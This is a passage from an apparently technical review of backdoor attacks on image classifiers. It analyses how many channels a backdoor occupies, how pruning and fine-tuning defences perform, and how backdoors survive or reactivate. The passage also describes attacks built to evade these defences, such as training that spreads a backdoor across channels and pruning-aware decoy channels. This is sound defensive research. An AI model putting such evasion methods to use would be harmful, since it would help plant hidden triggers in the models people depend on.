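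Editing only the final layer leaves every convolutional channel computing exactly what it did before the attack. Each channel's TAC for a given trigger, batch-normalization record and Lipschitz score stay the same, so tests that use these measures to look for backdoor channels give the same results before and after the flip. A researcher could correctly find that a channel responds strongly to the trigger and that the attack depends on that channel, but wrongly conclude that the attacker created the response.

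This applies to much of the literature on bit flips, because earlier attacks on deployed networks concentrate on the final classification layer (Ahmed, 2024, *Deep TROJ*). These attacks use features the network already had.

### Edited backdoors and learned ones

The attacker partly chooses how many features a backdoor uses. In Targeted Bit Trojan, each edited weight connects a different feature to the target class. On the same ResNet-18 design and dataset, Rakin and colleagues used 10, 24, 48, 97, 145 or 188 of the layer's 512 features. With 10 features, the ASR was 79.70% and clean accuracy was 79.54%. With 97, the ASR was 93.23% and clean accuracy was 89.09%. Li, Meng and colleagues used one feature. Attackers can also deliberately train a network to spread a backdoor over many channels. These numbers do not measure where ordinary training would have put a backdoor.

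Two comparisons suggest that edited and learned backdoors differ inside the network, even when both have a high ASR. For each of two datasets, house numbers and CIFAR-10, *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* backdoored ten clean networks by poisoning and ten by hand, then slightly altered clean test images to make the networks misclassify them. The poisoned networks tended to give the target class as their wrong answer, much as Wu and Wang's did when their weights were perturbed. The handcrafted networks showed no such preference.

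Qi and colleagues used the trigger-reconstruction method from *Neural Cleanse* on two VGG-16 networks with the same trigger. The pattern they recovered from the poisoned network was small and matched the real trigger, but the one from the network with the one-channel path was much larger and looked like a bird, the target class. They suggest that the large, ordinary part of the network dominated the search, and the narrow path contributed too little to guide it.

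Poisoning doesn't inherently favour the smallest possible backdoor. The training loss rewards correct answers on clean images and the target class on triggered ones, but it doesn't directly penalise using more channels. Training might produce one strong trigger detector, several redundant ones, or small changes in channels that also respond to wings and wheels, as long as the answers are the same.

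Qi and colleagues showed that a path of one channel per layer can be enough for a simple patch, with almost no loss of accuracy in a wide network. A count of two for a poisoned BadNets network is therefore plausible, but their result is no reason to expect two in the next poisoned network, or to doubt a count of 40. The number has to be measured in each poisoned network.

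## How trigger, training and architecture change the number

Studies that compare backdoors rarely count how many channels each one needs. Most apply one pruning rule to several backdoored networks and report the attack success rate (ASR) after pruning. This is only indirect evidence of the number of channels, so it is better to start with the few direct counts.

### Counts for different triggers

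For each attack, the table gives the fewest channels that any of the pruning methods covered so far removed to bring the ASR below 10%. All the networks are ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10, and each has about 4,800 channels.

| Attack | Fewest channels removed | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 2 | Entropy |
| Blended | 2 | Entropy, batch norm |
| WaNet | 3 | Perturbation |
| Input-aware | 6 | Batch norm |
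| Refool | 6 | Batch norm |
| BadNets, all-to-all | 7 | Entropy |
| Clean-label, patches | 19 | Entropy |
| Sinusoidal | 30 | Magnitude |
| LIRA | 30 | Magnitude |
| Feature collision | 30 | Magnitude |
| DFST | 83 | Unlearn and recover |

Seven of the 11 attacks took fewer than 20 channels, or 0.4% of the network. Each figure is an upper bound, and the larger ones may be far above the true number. The three figures of 30 come from the magnitude ranking's fixed setting, and the 83 for DFST depends partly on how much accuracy loss its pruning rule allows.

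Most rows of the table differ in ranking as well as trigger, so their order is weak evidence about the triggers themselves. The two BadNets rows are easier to compare, because the pre-activation study used the same patch, dataset and rankings for both attacks and changed only the targets. The all-to-all attack took five more removals with the entropy ranking and seven more with the batch-norm ranking, as one would expect if the network also has to recognise what the picture shows. But retraining either network might shift its count by a few channels, so confirming the difference would take several networks of each kind.

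### Why a leftover success rate is not a count

The ASR that remains after pruning can make a backdoor carried by few channels look larger than one carried by many. Suppose five channels carry one backdoor and fifty carry another, and a pruning rule removes the first 100 channels on its list. If the fifty rank 1st to 50th and the five rank 101st to 105th, the rule removes the larger backdoor and leaves the smaller one intact.

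Zheng and colleagues compared their Lipschitz pruning with Wu and Wang's perturbation method on ResNet-18. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) that remained after pruning. SSBA is the sample-specific attack that makes invisible changes to images.

| Attack | Perturbation, CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz, CIFAR-10 | Perturbation, Tiny-ImageNet | Lipschitz, Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets, all-to-one | 5.40% | 1.38% | 3.93% | 0.61% |
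| BadNets, all-to-all | 86.22% | 1.06% | – | – |
| Trojan | 8.11% | 2.06% | 10.43% | 0.77% |
| Clean-label, patches | 11.76% | 2.84% | 15.69% | 0.41% |
| Blended | 5.03% | 1.90% | 0.61% | 0.74% |
| Input-aware | 10.61% | 9.88% | 4.67% | 8.70% |
| WaNet | 0.51% | 0.56% | 86.98% | 1.57% |
| SSBA | – | – | 1.01% | 0.42% |

On CIFAR-10, Lipschitz pruning left an attack success rate of 1.38% for all-to-one BadNets and 9.88% for the input-aware trigger, while the perturbation method left 86.22% for all-to-all BadNets. These rates are not enough to conclude that the input-aware backdoor has several times as many channels as all-to-one BadNets, or that all-to-all BadNets has far more still.

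The direct counts contradict the second conclusion. The pre-activation study came from the same group, and its starting ASRs for all-to-all BadNets, the blended trigger, the input-aware trigger and WaNet match those in this comparison to two decimals, so the two papers very probably used the same networks. If they did, the perturbation method left an ASR of 86.22% in a network where entropy pruning disabled the backdoor by removing seven channels.

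The perturbation method lowered clean accuracy from 94.60% to 90.29% in the all-to-all network, so it was removing useful channels while missing some that the backdoor needed. The same happened with WaNet on Tiny-ImageNet, where clean accuracy fell from 60.76% to 54.82% and the attack success rate was still 86.98%. Lipschitz pruning reduced that rate to 1.57% and lowered clean accuracy by only 1.2 points.

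The perturbation method can work about as well against attacks with several targets as against those with one. In Wu and Wang's own tests, it left an attack success rate of 0.88% for an all-to-one input-aware attack and 0.86% for the all-to-all version.

Three of the perturbation results on CIFAR-10 (BadNets all-to-one, input-aware and WaNet) may be copying errors, because Zheng and colleagues list exactly the same ASRs and clean accuracies for another defence. But the mistake is probably in the other defence's column, since its entries average 3.67% while the paper reports 4.30%. The perturbation column's reported average matches its entries.

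### Taking the best result for each attack

If pruning a set of channels disables the backdoor, the smallest disabling set is no larger than that set. A failed attempt shows only that the channels removed weren't a disabling set, so when researchers have tried several pruning methods on the same network, the most successful one is the most informative.

In *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, Xu and Koffas and two co-authors ran four pruning methods against 12 attacks on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, with 5% of the training images poisoned by default. Five of the attacks are new here:

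- AdvDoor uses an adversarial perturbation as its trigger, a faint pattern that an optimiser designs to push pictures towards the target class.
- Narcissus is a clean-label attack that also builds its trigger from features of the target class.
- Adap-blend uses a blended trigger but leaves some triggered training images correctly labelled.
- SSDT responds to the trigger only on pictures from chosen classes.
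- DFBA involves no training, and its attackers write the backdoor into one neuron per layer.

| Attack | Fine-pruning | Perturbation | Lipschitz | Unlearn and recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 71.71% | 1.06% | 49.02% | 13.82% |
| Blended | 99.99% | 0.33% | 0.54% | 57.98% |
| Input-aware | 1.22% | 0.71% | 0.74% | 0.42% |
| WaNet | 4.60% | 0.49% | 2.12% | 3.17% |
| Bpp | 18.89% | 2.97% | 1.89% | 5.79% |
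| Clean-label, patches | 93.57% | 24.43% | 0.38% | 33.60% |
| DFST | 93.84% | 3.72% | 3.53% | 12.68% |
| SSDT | 0.80% | 0.60% | 1.20% | 3.30% |
| DFBA | 0.03% | 9.55% | 9.57% | 0.90% |
| AdvDoor | 98.69% | 28.83% | 6.13% | 44.60% |
| Adap-blend | 95.50% | 67.73% | 99.62% | 1.56% |
| Narcissus | 96.54% | 49.18% | 97.82% | 94.59% |

For 10 of the 12 attacks, at least one method brought the ASR below 7% while lowering clean accuracy by less than five points. One method also stopped Adap-blend, but it lowered accuracy from 92.74% to 78.63%. Narcissus was the only attack that resisted all four methods. The methods were much less effective individually. Fine-pruning, for example, failed against seven attacks.

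Backdoors with nearly invisible triggers were easier to remove than those with visible ones. Averaged over the four methods, the remaining attack success rate was 2.59% for WaNet and 0.77% for the input-aware attack, compared with 33.90% for BadNets and 39.71% for the blended trigger. Xu and Koffas suggest that a network has to develop more influential features to detect a slight change to the picture, and that these features are easier to find. Under the entropy ranking, the order had appeared to be the opposite, with far more removals for WaNet than for BadNets. Both results depend on how well the rankings suit each trigger.

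DFBA provides a rough calibration because its attackers chose its size, one neuron per layer. The perturbation and Lipschitz methods still left higher ASRs for DFBA than for WaNet or the input-aware attack. An ASR just under 10% may only mean that the measurement included images of the target class.

### The same trigger in other studies and datasets

After Lipschitz pruning, the attack success rate of all-to-one BadNets was 1.38% in Zheng and colleagues' experiment and 49.02% in Xu and Koffas's. Both groups put a 3-by-3 patch on CIFAR-10 images and trained a ResNet-18. Zheng and colleagues started from a learning rate of 0.1 and trained for 150 epochs, while Xu and Koffas used 0.01 and 200 epochs. Zheng and colleagues also poisoned 10% of the data and Xu and Koffas 5%, but at 5% Zheng and colleagues still report a success rate of only 6.42%. Results for the same trigger can therefore vary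 much more between studies than results for different triggers vary within a study.

Xu and Koffas also ran Lipschitz pruning on German traffic signs, again with a ResNet-18, and on a 200-class subset of ImageNet with InceptionNeXt, a more recent convolutional design.

| Attack | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | ImageNet subset, InceptionNeXt |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 49.02% | 0.47% | 64.86% |
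| Blended | 0.54% | 0.00% | 23.38% |
| Input-aware | 0.74% | 14.63% | 84.49% |
| WaNet | 2.12% | 18.14% | 99.78% |
| Bpp | 1.89% | 2.29% | 2.34% |
| AdvDoor | 6.13% | 66.39% | 100% |

BadNets was much easier to remove on traffic signs than on CIFAR-10, while WaNet, the input-aware attack and AdvDoor were harder to remove. The ranking of the attacks would have been more stable if each trigger had its own typical number of channels and the leftover ASR measured it. Only Bpp, the attack that reduces the number of colours, gave nearly the same result everywhere.

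The ImageNet results differ from the others in image size, number of classes and architecture, so we can't tell from them which of these made pruning fail. The number of classes alone is an unlikely cause, because Lipschitz pruning with a higher threshold reduced WaNet's attack success rate to 1.57% on Tiny-ImageNet, which also has 200 classes.

### Clean-label triggers

Lipschitz pruning had the least room for error against the clean-label attack with corner patches. This attack also required far more removals than BadNets in the pre-activation study, so its channels may stand out less than those of other attacks.

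One possible reason is that the network can recognise a marked plane without using the patch, so a strong patch detector is less necessary.

But other clean-label attacks don't fit this pattern. Of the six attacks Wu and Wang tested, the clean-label patches had the highest ASR after perturbation pruning, at 3.98%, and the sinusoidal stripes, also a clean-label attack, had the lowest, at 0.28%. Xu and Koffas reduced the patch attack's ASR to 0.38% with Lipschitz pruning alone, so its channels in their network must have had conspicuous weights. That pruning also lowered clean accuracy by 3.4 points.

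Narcissus, the most resistant attack in their comparison, is also clean-label, but its trigger resembles the target class. The channels that detect this trigger may be the same ones that recognise ordinary members of the class. Removing them would then damage clean accuracy, so a backdoor can resist pruning even if it uses few channels.

The July 2026 spiking-network study, *Temporal Poisoning*, makes this argument for clean-label attacks in general, after finding that removing the quietest units did little to its backdoor. Several features of the experiment limit what it implies for ordinary convolutional networks:

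- The trigger changes the timing of the events in a whole recording, which is very different from adding a small patch to a picture.
- The networks trained on clean data before they saw any poisoned recordings. On the gesture dataset, they made 54 passes through clean data and then ten through poisoned data. Their units had already learned to recognise gestures, so they may have built the trigger detector out of busy units for that reason.
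- The researchers pruned only the last layer of spiking units before the output, which had between 128 and 2,048 units. Quiet units in earlier layers could have mattered.
- They didn't train networks on the same trigger with false labels. Without that comparison, the result can't show that the clean labels were responsible.

The last two could be tested by training ordinary ResNet-18 networks with the same patch, number of poisoned images and target class, changing only whether the poisoned images come from the target class or carry false labels. Pruning channels in every layer according to their activity on clean images would then show whether the labels change which channels the attack needs.

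### Spreading the backdoor on purpose

Xu and Koffas mainly argue that a backdoor remains visible in a network's parameters even when the trigger is hidden in the picture or when triggered and clean pictures look alike in the network's internal features. As evidence, they computed the trigger-activated change (TAC) of the 512 channels in the last layer of backdoored ResNet-18s. The values were much higher than in clean networks, and a few channels stood well above the rest. They plot these values but don't report how many channels stood out.

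They then pruned every channel whose TAC exceeded a threshold. For each of ten existing attacks, they found a threshold at which the ASR was low and clean accuracy was still high. Since removing the channels with the highest TAC stopped the attack, TAC in these networks identified channels the attack depended on, not just channels that responded to the trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues found that pruning by a reconstructed TAC often failed. Pruning by the true TAC seems to work better, which suggests that the reconstruction caused the failures. However, the comparison favours the true TAC, because Xu and Koffas could choose the best threshold for each attack after seeing the results, whereas the result for the reconstruction came from one fixed pruning ratio.

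Grond, the researchers' own attack, has a different distribution of TAC values, with no small group of channels standing out. Its trigger is a faint adversarial perturbation, and the attacker uses control over training to keep any channel from becoming prominent. Pruning the channels with the highest TAC values reduces clean accuracy. With 5% poisoning, the four pruning methods left ASRs between 85.22% and 99.73%.

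Training accounted for most of the difference. AdvDoor used the same trigger and target class as Grond, but Lipschitz pruning reduced its attack success rate to 6.13%, compared with 87.89% for Grond. When Xu and Koffas added their training procedure to existing attacks, BadNets, the blended trigger, AdvDoor, Narcissus and Adap-blend became clearly harder to remove with the perturbation method, while WaNet, Bpp and the input-aware attack changed only slightly. A BadNets backdoor is therefore concentrated in a few channels because of ordinary training, and an attacker who controls training can make it less concentrated without changing the patch.

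Grond's success still depended on the trigger. When Xu and Koffas replaced the perturbation with random noise of the same strength, the attack failed even before any pruning, with an ASR of 1.28%. A perturbation designed separately for each image gave an ASR of 69.33%, and the universal perturbation that Grond uses gave 98.04%.

Such a perturbation might fool even a network with no backdoor, which would inflate the ASR left after pruning. The results don't include its success rate on such a network. Adversarial training, which teaches a network to withstand these perturbations, is a partial check. It raised the ResNet-18's accuracy under a standard adversarial attack from 3.82% to 62.24% but lowered Grond's ASR only from 98.04% to 89.69%. Most of the effect therefore seems to come from a learned backdoor.

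Xu and Koffas conclude that Grond spreads the backdoor over more neurons. The pruning curve alone doesn't establish this, because a backdoor carried by a few channels that also recognise the target class would produce a similar curve. Breaking down the lost accuracy by class could distinguish the two explanations. If pruning mainly damaged recognition of birds, Grond's target class, that would favour shared channels, while a similar loss for every class would favour a backdoor spread over many channels.

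*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad et al., 2026) reports similar resistance to pruning for a backdoor built from a direction that already separates two classes in a ResNet-18. After pruning to a 5% loss of clean accuracy, ASRs were still 66% to 100%.

### Architecture

Wu and Wang tested their perturbation method on BadNets backdoors in four architectures: ResNet-18, ResNet-50, VGG-19 and MobileNet-V2, a small network intended for phones. No single pruning percentage suited all four. In ResNet-18, the ASR became low only after they pruned about 5% of the neurons. In MobileNet-V2, pruning more than 5% caused a large drop in clean accuracy.

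These percentages are of very different totals. Five percent is about 240 channels in ResNet-18, roughly 850 in the standard MobileNet-V2 and 1,330 in ResNet-50. The 5% for ResNet-18 also reflects how the channels were ranked more than how many the backdoor uses, since entropy pruning needed far fewer removals. The drop in MobileNet-V2 shows how little pruning that network tolerates, not how many channels its backdoor uses.

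Pruning by a fixed threshold on the mask values worked better across architectures than pruning a fixed percentage of neurons. Any threshold between 0.2 and 0.5 gave a low attack success rate and high clean accuracy in all four networks. Wu and Wang had to halve the perturbation budget for MobileNet-V2, because the optimisation failed at the usual value.

Zheng and colleagues tested Lipschitz pruning against BadNets in ResNets, VGGs and SENets of several depths. A SENet learns to strengthen or weaken each channel depending on the picture. Thresholds of 3 to 4 standard deviations generally worked well, but VGG-16 did best at about 9, which didn't work on the other designs.

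A threshold that high puts a limit on the number of channels. The bound used earlier for a threshold of 3 becomes 1/(1 + 9²), or 1.2% of a layer. That allows six channels in a layer of 512, three in a layer of 256, one in a layer of 128 and none in a layer of 64. The standard VGG-16 has six, three, two and two convolutional layers of these widths, so the rule can remove at most

6 × 6 + 3 × 3 + 2 × 1 + 2 × 0 = 47

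of its 4,224 convolutional channels. If the attack fails at this threshold, as it should for 9 to be the best choice, then removing 47 channels or fewer is enough to disable BadNets in that network. The true number could be far lower.

A high threshold also means that the backdoor channels in VGG-16 have extreme scores. Zheng and colleagues found that VGGs and SENets were less sensitive than ResNets to the choice of threshold, which suggests a wider gap between backdoor channels and the rest. The absence of shortcut connections in VGG may not explain this, because SENets can have them, and none of these experiments added or removed shortcuts while keeping the rest of the design fixed. The experiments also don't isolate the effects of width and depth, because ResNet-50 differs from ResNet-18 in both, as well as in the structure of its blocks.

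The Lipschitz score may not work at all against some triggers in InceptionNeXt. Xu and Koffas trained the network on CIFAR-10 with Grond's trigger, once with the training procedure that hides conspicuous channels and once without it. Lipschitz pruning left an ASR of about 97% in both networks and changed clean accuracy by about 0.1 points. Because pruning failed even without the hiding procedure, its failure is not evidence that the backdoor was more widely spread.

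### Poisoning rate

Zheng and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned images, but their table of results conflicts with the rest of the paper. These are the ASRs left after Lipschitz pruning, with the poisoning rates as printed:

| Poisoning rate as printed | BadNets, all-to-one | BadNets, all-to-all | Trojan | Clean-label | Blended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.38% | 1.06% | 0.92% | 2.84% | 1.90% |
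| 5% | 6.42% | 0.76% | 5.56% | 5.96% | 2.34% |
| 10% | 2.76% | 0.74% | 3.32% | 10.04% | 0.83% |

The worst clean-label result, about 10%, occurs at a poisoning rate of 1% according to the paper's text, but at a poisoning rate of 10% according to its table. The paper's default poisoning rate is 10%, but nearly all the figures in the table row labelled 1% also appear in its main results.

The labels on the first and last rows may have been swapped, which would explain both conflicts. The results before pruning also suggest a swap. The networks in the row labelled 10% had higher clean accuracy than those in the row labelled 1%, although training on more mislabelled images should lower it. Their blended attack had a success rate of only 83.63%, compared with 100% in the row labelled 1%, when more poisoned images should make the attack stronger.

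Swapping the labels reverses the only clear trend in the table. The clean-label attack becomes harder to prune as the share of poisoned images grows in the printed table, but as the share shrinks after the swap, as the text describes. BadNets and the Trojan attack show no steady trend with either labelling, since both were hardest to prune at 5%.

For Grond, lowering the poisoning rate from 5% to 0.5% made little difference. The most successful of the four pruning methods left an attack success rate of 85.22% at 5% poisoning, 87.56% at 1% and 84.04% at 0.5%. But when Xu and Koffas gave the poisoned images false labels, Lipschitz pruning left 100% at 5% poisoning, 40.83% at 1% and 97.03% at 0.5%. Such large changes between neighbouring rates probably reflect differences between individual training runs. Measuring the effect of the poisoning rate would require training several networks at each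 rate and counting the channels removed from each.

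## What survives after the identified channels are pruned

Most of the counts so far come from pruning channels until the ASR is low. A low ASR means that the attacker's trigger has stopped working, which can happen in four ways:

- Pruning has removed the mechanism, and the network treats the trigger like any other pattern.
- A weaker copy of the backdoor remains. The trigger still raises the target class's score, but rarely by enough to change the answer.
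- The original trigger fails, but a slightly altered one works.
- The attack fails for now but returns after further training.

A single pruned network can fit the last three descriptions at once.

### Leftover channels

In the earlier eight-channel example, each channel adds 2 to the score for "plane" when the trigger appears, and "truck" leads by 5 on a clean picture. Pruning six of the eight channels stops the attack, because the other two add only 4. Those two still respond to the trigger, so a small change can bring the attack back.

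| Situation after pruning six channels | Lead of "truck" without the trigger | Added to "plane" by the trigger | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 5 | 4 | truck |
| Original trigger on a less clear picture of a truck | 3 | 4 | plane |
| Altered trigger that excites the two channels 50% more | 5 | 6 | plane |
| Further training that makes their effect 30% larger | 5 | 5.2 | plane |

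A search for the smallest disabling set is likely to leave some backdoor channels in place, because it stops as soon as the attack fails. Pruning all eight would leave none to reactivate, but it would also remove any other function the last two serve.

If "truck" leads by 5 on every test picture, the ASR is zero after both six and eight removals. The score for "plane" is more informative because adding the trigger still raises it by 4 after six removals but doesn't change it after eight.

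### A backdoor that shares its channels

Pruning can also fail because the backdoor has no channels of its own. After proposing a pruning defence in 2018, Liu and colleagues designed a "pruning-aware" attack to defeat it. The attacker controls the training and confines the clean and backdoor behaviour to the same channels. The layer's other channels are decoys that barely activate on clean images. A defender who starts by pruning the least active channels removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor intact.

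They tried this on the same three networks as before.

| Network | ASR before any defence | Pruning alone | ASR after fine-tuning alone | ASR after pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 99.8% | ASR falls only once clean accuracy is below 23% | 0% | 0% |
| Speech | 78.0% | Reaching an ASR of 13% lowers clean accuracy by 55% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | 89.9% | Clean accuracy falls while the ASR stays high | 41.9% | 36.6% |

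The shared channels made up about 3% of the last convolutional layer in the traffic-sign network and 15% in the speech network. A backdoor can therefore occupy very few channels and still be impossible to prune without ruining the classifier.

Liu and colleagues attribute the success of fine-tuning to the fact that clean images activate the shared channels, so training on those images changes the channels' weights. The traffic-sign results fit this explanation, because fine-tuning alone left an ASR of 92.1% for the ordinary attack and 41.9% for the pruning-aware one. But the speech results don't fit, because fine-tuning worked slightly worse against the pruning-aware attack, leaving an ASR of 52.0%, compared with 43.5% for the ordinary attack. Pruning before fine-tuning reduced the speech attack's ASR to zero, although pruning should have removed only decoys. Either pruning also removed some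 shared channels, or removing the decoys changed how the network responded to fine-tuning.

Liu and colleagues don't claim that fine-pruning will stop every attack. An attacker might supply weights from which fine-tuning on clean data leads to a nearby solution that still contains the backdoor. To counter this, Liu and colleagues suggest that the defender add random noise to the weights before fine-tuning. Enough noise must erase any backdoor, since the defender would eventually be training a new network from scratch, but they leave open how much is needed.

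### Relearning after pruning

Further training can test whether pruning left anything behind. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) briefly trained repaired networks on a small set of images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. A network that has kept part of a backdoor should relearn it faster than a network that never had one. As a control, they gave clean networks the same training. They ran every experiment three times and averaged the results.

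The only pruning method tested was Wu and Wang's perturbation pruning, with results reported only for CIFAR-10. Each entry below gives the attack success rate (ASR) after pruning, then after the brief training. DenseNet-161 is a deep convolutional network in which each layer also receives the outputs of earlier layers.

| Attack | ResNet-18, 1% poisoned | ResNet-18, 5% poisoned | ResNet-50, 5% poisoned | DenseNet-161, 5% poisoned |
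|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 0.60% → 87.11% | 4.24% → 100% | 1.01% → 92.02% | – |
| Blended | 0.29% → 0.82% | 0.30% → 54.93% | 0.30% → 76.51% | 4.56% → 93.72% |
| SSBA | 1.13% → 48.21% | 0.44% → 82.74% | 2.08% → 85.51% | 2.74% → 47.47% |
| Clean-label | – | 0.92% → 97.92% | 6.32% → 81.14% | 1.58% → 71.10% |
| Clean network, highest ASR after the same training | 2.77% | 8.12% | 4.44% | 4.64% |

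Pruning couldn't disable BadNets on DenseNet-161. Min and colleagues left out the clean-label attack at 1% poisoning because it was hard for most defences to remove.

In 13 of the 14 cases, the pruned network relearned the trigger far better than a clean network learned it. These pruned networks had passed the usual test, with a low ASR and high clean accuracy, but some part of the backdoor must have remained and helped them relearn the trigger.

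The exception is the blended trigger at 1% poisoning. After the brief training, the pruned network's ASR was 0.82%, lower than the clean network's, so by this test pruning had removed the mechanism. Three fine-tuning methods also disabled this attack, but their networks relearned it to an ASR of 95% or more. A network that still had its backdoor could therefore relearn this trigger from a few examples, and the pruned network apparently kept too little of its backdoor to do so. At 5% and 10% poisoning, the blended attack returned in the pruned ResNet-18, to ASRs of 55% and 77%.

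The test has two weaknesses. Min and colleagues used very few triggered images because with more of them, even a clean network learns the BadNets trigger. Their results therefore show faster relearning at one chosen setting and can't be converted into a number of surviving channels. The clean control networks also had not been pruned, and pruning might make any network quicker to learn a new pattern, for instance if training can reuse the emptied channels. A clean network with the same number of channels pruned would have been a closer control.

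### Relearning after fine-tuning

Min and colleagues gave the same brief training to networks repaired by changing the weights instead of removing channels. The table shows averages over the four attacks on ResNet-18 at 5% poisoning.

| Repair | How it works | ASR after repair | ASR after the brief training |
|---|---|---|---|
| i-BAU | Trains the network to withstand adversarial perturbations | 2.9% | 98.3% |
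| FT-SAM | Fine-tunes towards weights that small changes hardly harm | 3.0% | 87.3% |
| FST | Resets the final layer and shifts the features during fine-tuning | 0.7% | 93.9% |
| BTI-DBF | Reconstructs the trigger and trains on it with correct labels | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Path-Aware Minimization | Uses a reconstructed trigger and moves the weights further from the backdoored ones | 2.2% | 4.6% |
| Exact purification | Trains on the real trigger with correct labels | 1.3% | 2.2% |
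| None (clean network) | – | 0.7% | 2.7% |

For perturbation pruning, the corresponding averages are 1.5% and 83.9%. Pruning therefore left slightly less of the backdoor to relearn than the first four methods in the table did, but much more than a clean network has. Some backdoors returned less fully. On ResNet-50, BadNets came back to only 18% after i-BAU, as did the clean-label attack after FT-SAM.

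Exact purification requires the trigger, which an ordinary defender doesn't have. Min and colleagues included it to check whether a repaired network can resist relearning the backdoor at all. But passing their test doesn't prove that the trigger-detecting channels are gone. Training on triggered trucks with the label "truck" may make later layers ignore those channels, and the brief training then has to reverse that change first. Path-Aware Minimization, Min and colleagues' own method, may work in the same way.

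They explain the difference between the repairs by how far each one moves the weights. If W₀ holds the backdoored network's weights and W₁ the repaired network's, then

(1 − t) W₀ + t W₁

gives a series of networks between the two, with the backdoored one at t = 0 and the repaired one at t = 1. For most repairs, the ASR climbed above 20% once t was below 0.5. With exact purification, it stayed at 2% or less until t was below 0.2. Min and colleagues conclude that the usual repairs stop too close to the backdoored network, so a little training can bring them back.

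This measurement is less informative for pruned networks. If pruning only set some weights to zero, moving from t = 1 towards t = 0 just restores those weights, so the attack must return at some point on the way, regardless of what pruning left in the other channels.

### Further training on clean images only

The brief training in these experiments included triggered images, so the networks could have relearned part of the attack from it. Lin and colleagues used only clean images. They first selected weights by clean unlearning and set them to zero, which reduced the ASR of four attacks to 0.00% but also damaged clean accuracy. They then compared ordinary fine-tuning with a version that penalises large gradients. The penalty was meant to keep the backdoor from coming back, because neurons in backdoored networks had shown larger gradients than those in clean ones. The low-frequency attack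 uses a trigger that varies smoothly across the picture.

| Attack | Clean accuracy with weights at zero | ASR with weights at zero | ASR after ordinary fine-tuning | ASR after penalised fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 80.94% | 0.00% | 1.69% | 1.37% |
| Blended | 82.72% | 0.00% | 6.39% | 2.61% |
| Low-frequency | 82.42% | 0.00% | 5.57% | 2.64% |
| SSBA | 83.10% | 0.00% | 7.60% | 1.66% |

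Part of this increase may be unrelated to the backdoor. If ordinary errors were spread evenly over the wrong classes, they would give an ASR of about 2% at a clean accuracy of 81% and about 1% at 91%, the level after fine-tuning. An ASR of 0.00% therefore suggests that zeroing the weights had also made the network less likely to predict the target class. The 1.69% for BadNets after fine-tuning is close to the expected 1%, so it is weak evidence that the backdoor is returning.

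The SSBA result is more convincing because the penalised version serves as a control. Both versions started from the same network and reached about the same clean accuracy, but one had an ASR of 7.60% and the other 1.66%, a gap that recovering the target class can't explain. Some of the backdoor had survived outside the zeroed weights, and clean training strengthened it slightly. Even at 7.60%, the attack was far weaker than the original, which succeeded on 98% of images.

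### Altered triggers

An attacker who can't retrain the network can still change the trigger. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) searched for small changes that would make a failed trigger work again. They tested networks repaired by six defences: Neural Cleanse, NAD, i-BAU, FT-SAM, SAU and FST. None of these is a pruning method, so the results are only indirect evidence about pruned networks.

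On CIFAR-10 with a variant of ResNet-18, the four most successful defences left average attack success rates of 2% to 7% over seven attacks. Altered triggers raised these averages to between 85% and 96% when the search for them could use the network's weights, and to between 43% and 75% when it could only query the network. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the defences leave the original backdoors dormant rather than eliminating them.

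Their control weakens that conclusion. They also ran the search on clean networks, which had no backdoor to reactivate. The table compares the resulting ASRs with the averages over all six defences.

| Dataset and network | Clean network, weights known | Repaired networks, weights known | Clean network, queries only | Repaired networks, queries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 85.00% | 93.92% | 56.98% | 59.93% |
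| CIFAR-10, VGG-19 | 68.80% | 85.15% | 43.60% | 51.04% |
| Traffic signs, ResNet-18 | 53.33% | 67.14% | 50.87% | 61.81% |
| Tiny-ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 39.76% | 71.04% | 14.02% | 40.81% |

In the first row, most of the apparent reactivation also occurs in a network that never had a backdoor, because the search was mostly finding adversarial perturbations, which can fool almost any classifier. The averages for repaired networks include Neural Cleanse, which left four of the seven attacks at full strength. For the four most successful defences alone, the averages are 92.2% with the weights known and 58.5% with queries only, compared with 85.0% and 57.0% for the clean network.

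Tiny-ImageNet provides better evidence of a surviving backdoor. The gap there is 31 percentage points when the attacker knows the weights and 27 when the attacker can only query the network. With 200 classes, it may be harder to push images towards one class without an existing backdoor, which would make the backdoor's effect easier to see. The ideal control would be a clean network given the same defence, because some of these defences also change how a network reacts to adversarial perturbations.

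Min and colleagues ran into the same problem when they altered triggered images instead of retraining the network. Their first alterations also fooled a clean network, so they penalised alterations that affected a network repaired by exact purification, which stood in for a clean one. The new alterations raised the ASR on repaired networks by 66 percentage points on average and had little effect on clean networks. The size of this difference is hard to interpret because the search selected for it, but the search could hardly have found such alterations if repaired and clean networks responded to triggered images in the same way. The average covers perturbation pruning and four fine-tuning methods, so it doesn't show the effect on pruned networks alone.

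### Comparing the surviving channels directly

Zhu and colleagues also looked for the backdoor inside the repaired networks. In each layer, they took the channels with high TAC in the backdoored network and compared their responses to triggered images across networks. They used a similarity measure that equals 1 for identical responses. Their backdoor existence coefficient is the average over all layers of

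(S_DA − S_CA) / (S_AA − S_CA)

where S_DA is the similarity between the repaired and the backdoored network, S_CA is the similarity between a clean and the backdoored network, and S_AA is the backdoored network's similarity to itself. If S_DA is 0.8 and S_CA is 0.3 in some layer, that layer contributes 0.5/0.7, or about 0.71. The clean network scores 0 by definition and the backdoored network scores 1.

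The coefficients stayed high in repaired networks whose ASR was close to zero. However, a repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, while a clean network is trained separately, so the repaired network would probably resemble the backdoored one more closely than a clean network would, even if the repair had removed every trace of the backdoor. Computing the coefficient for channels with low TAC would show how much of the similarity comes from shared weights.

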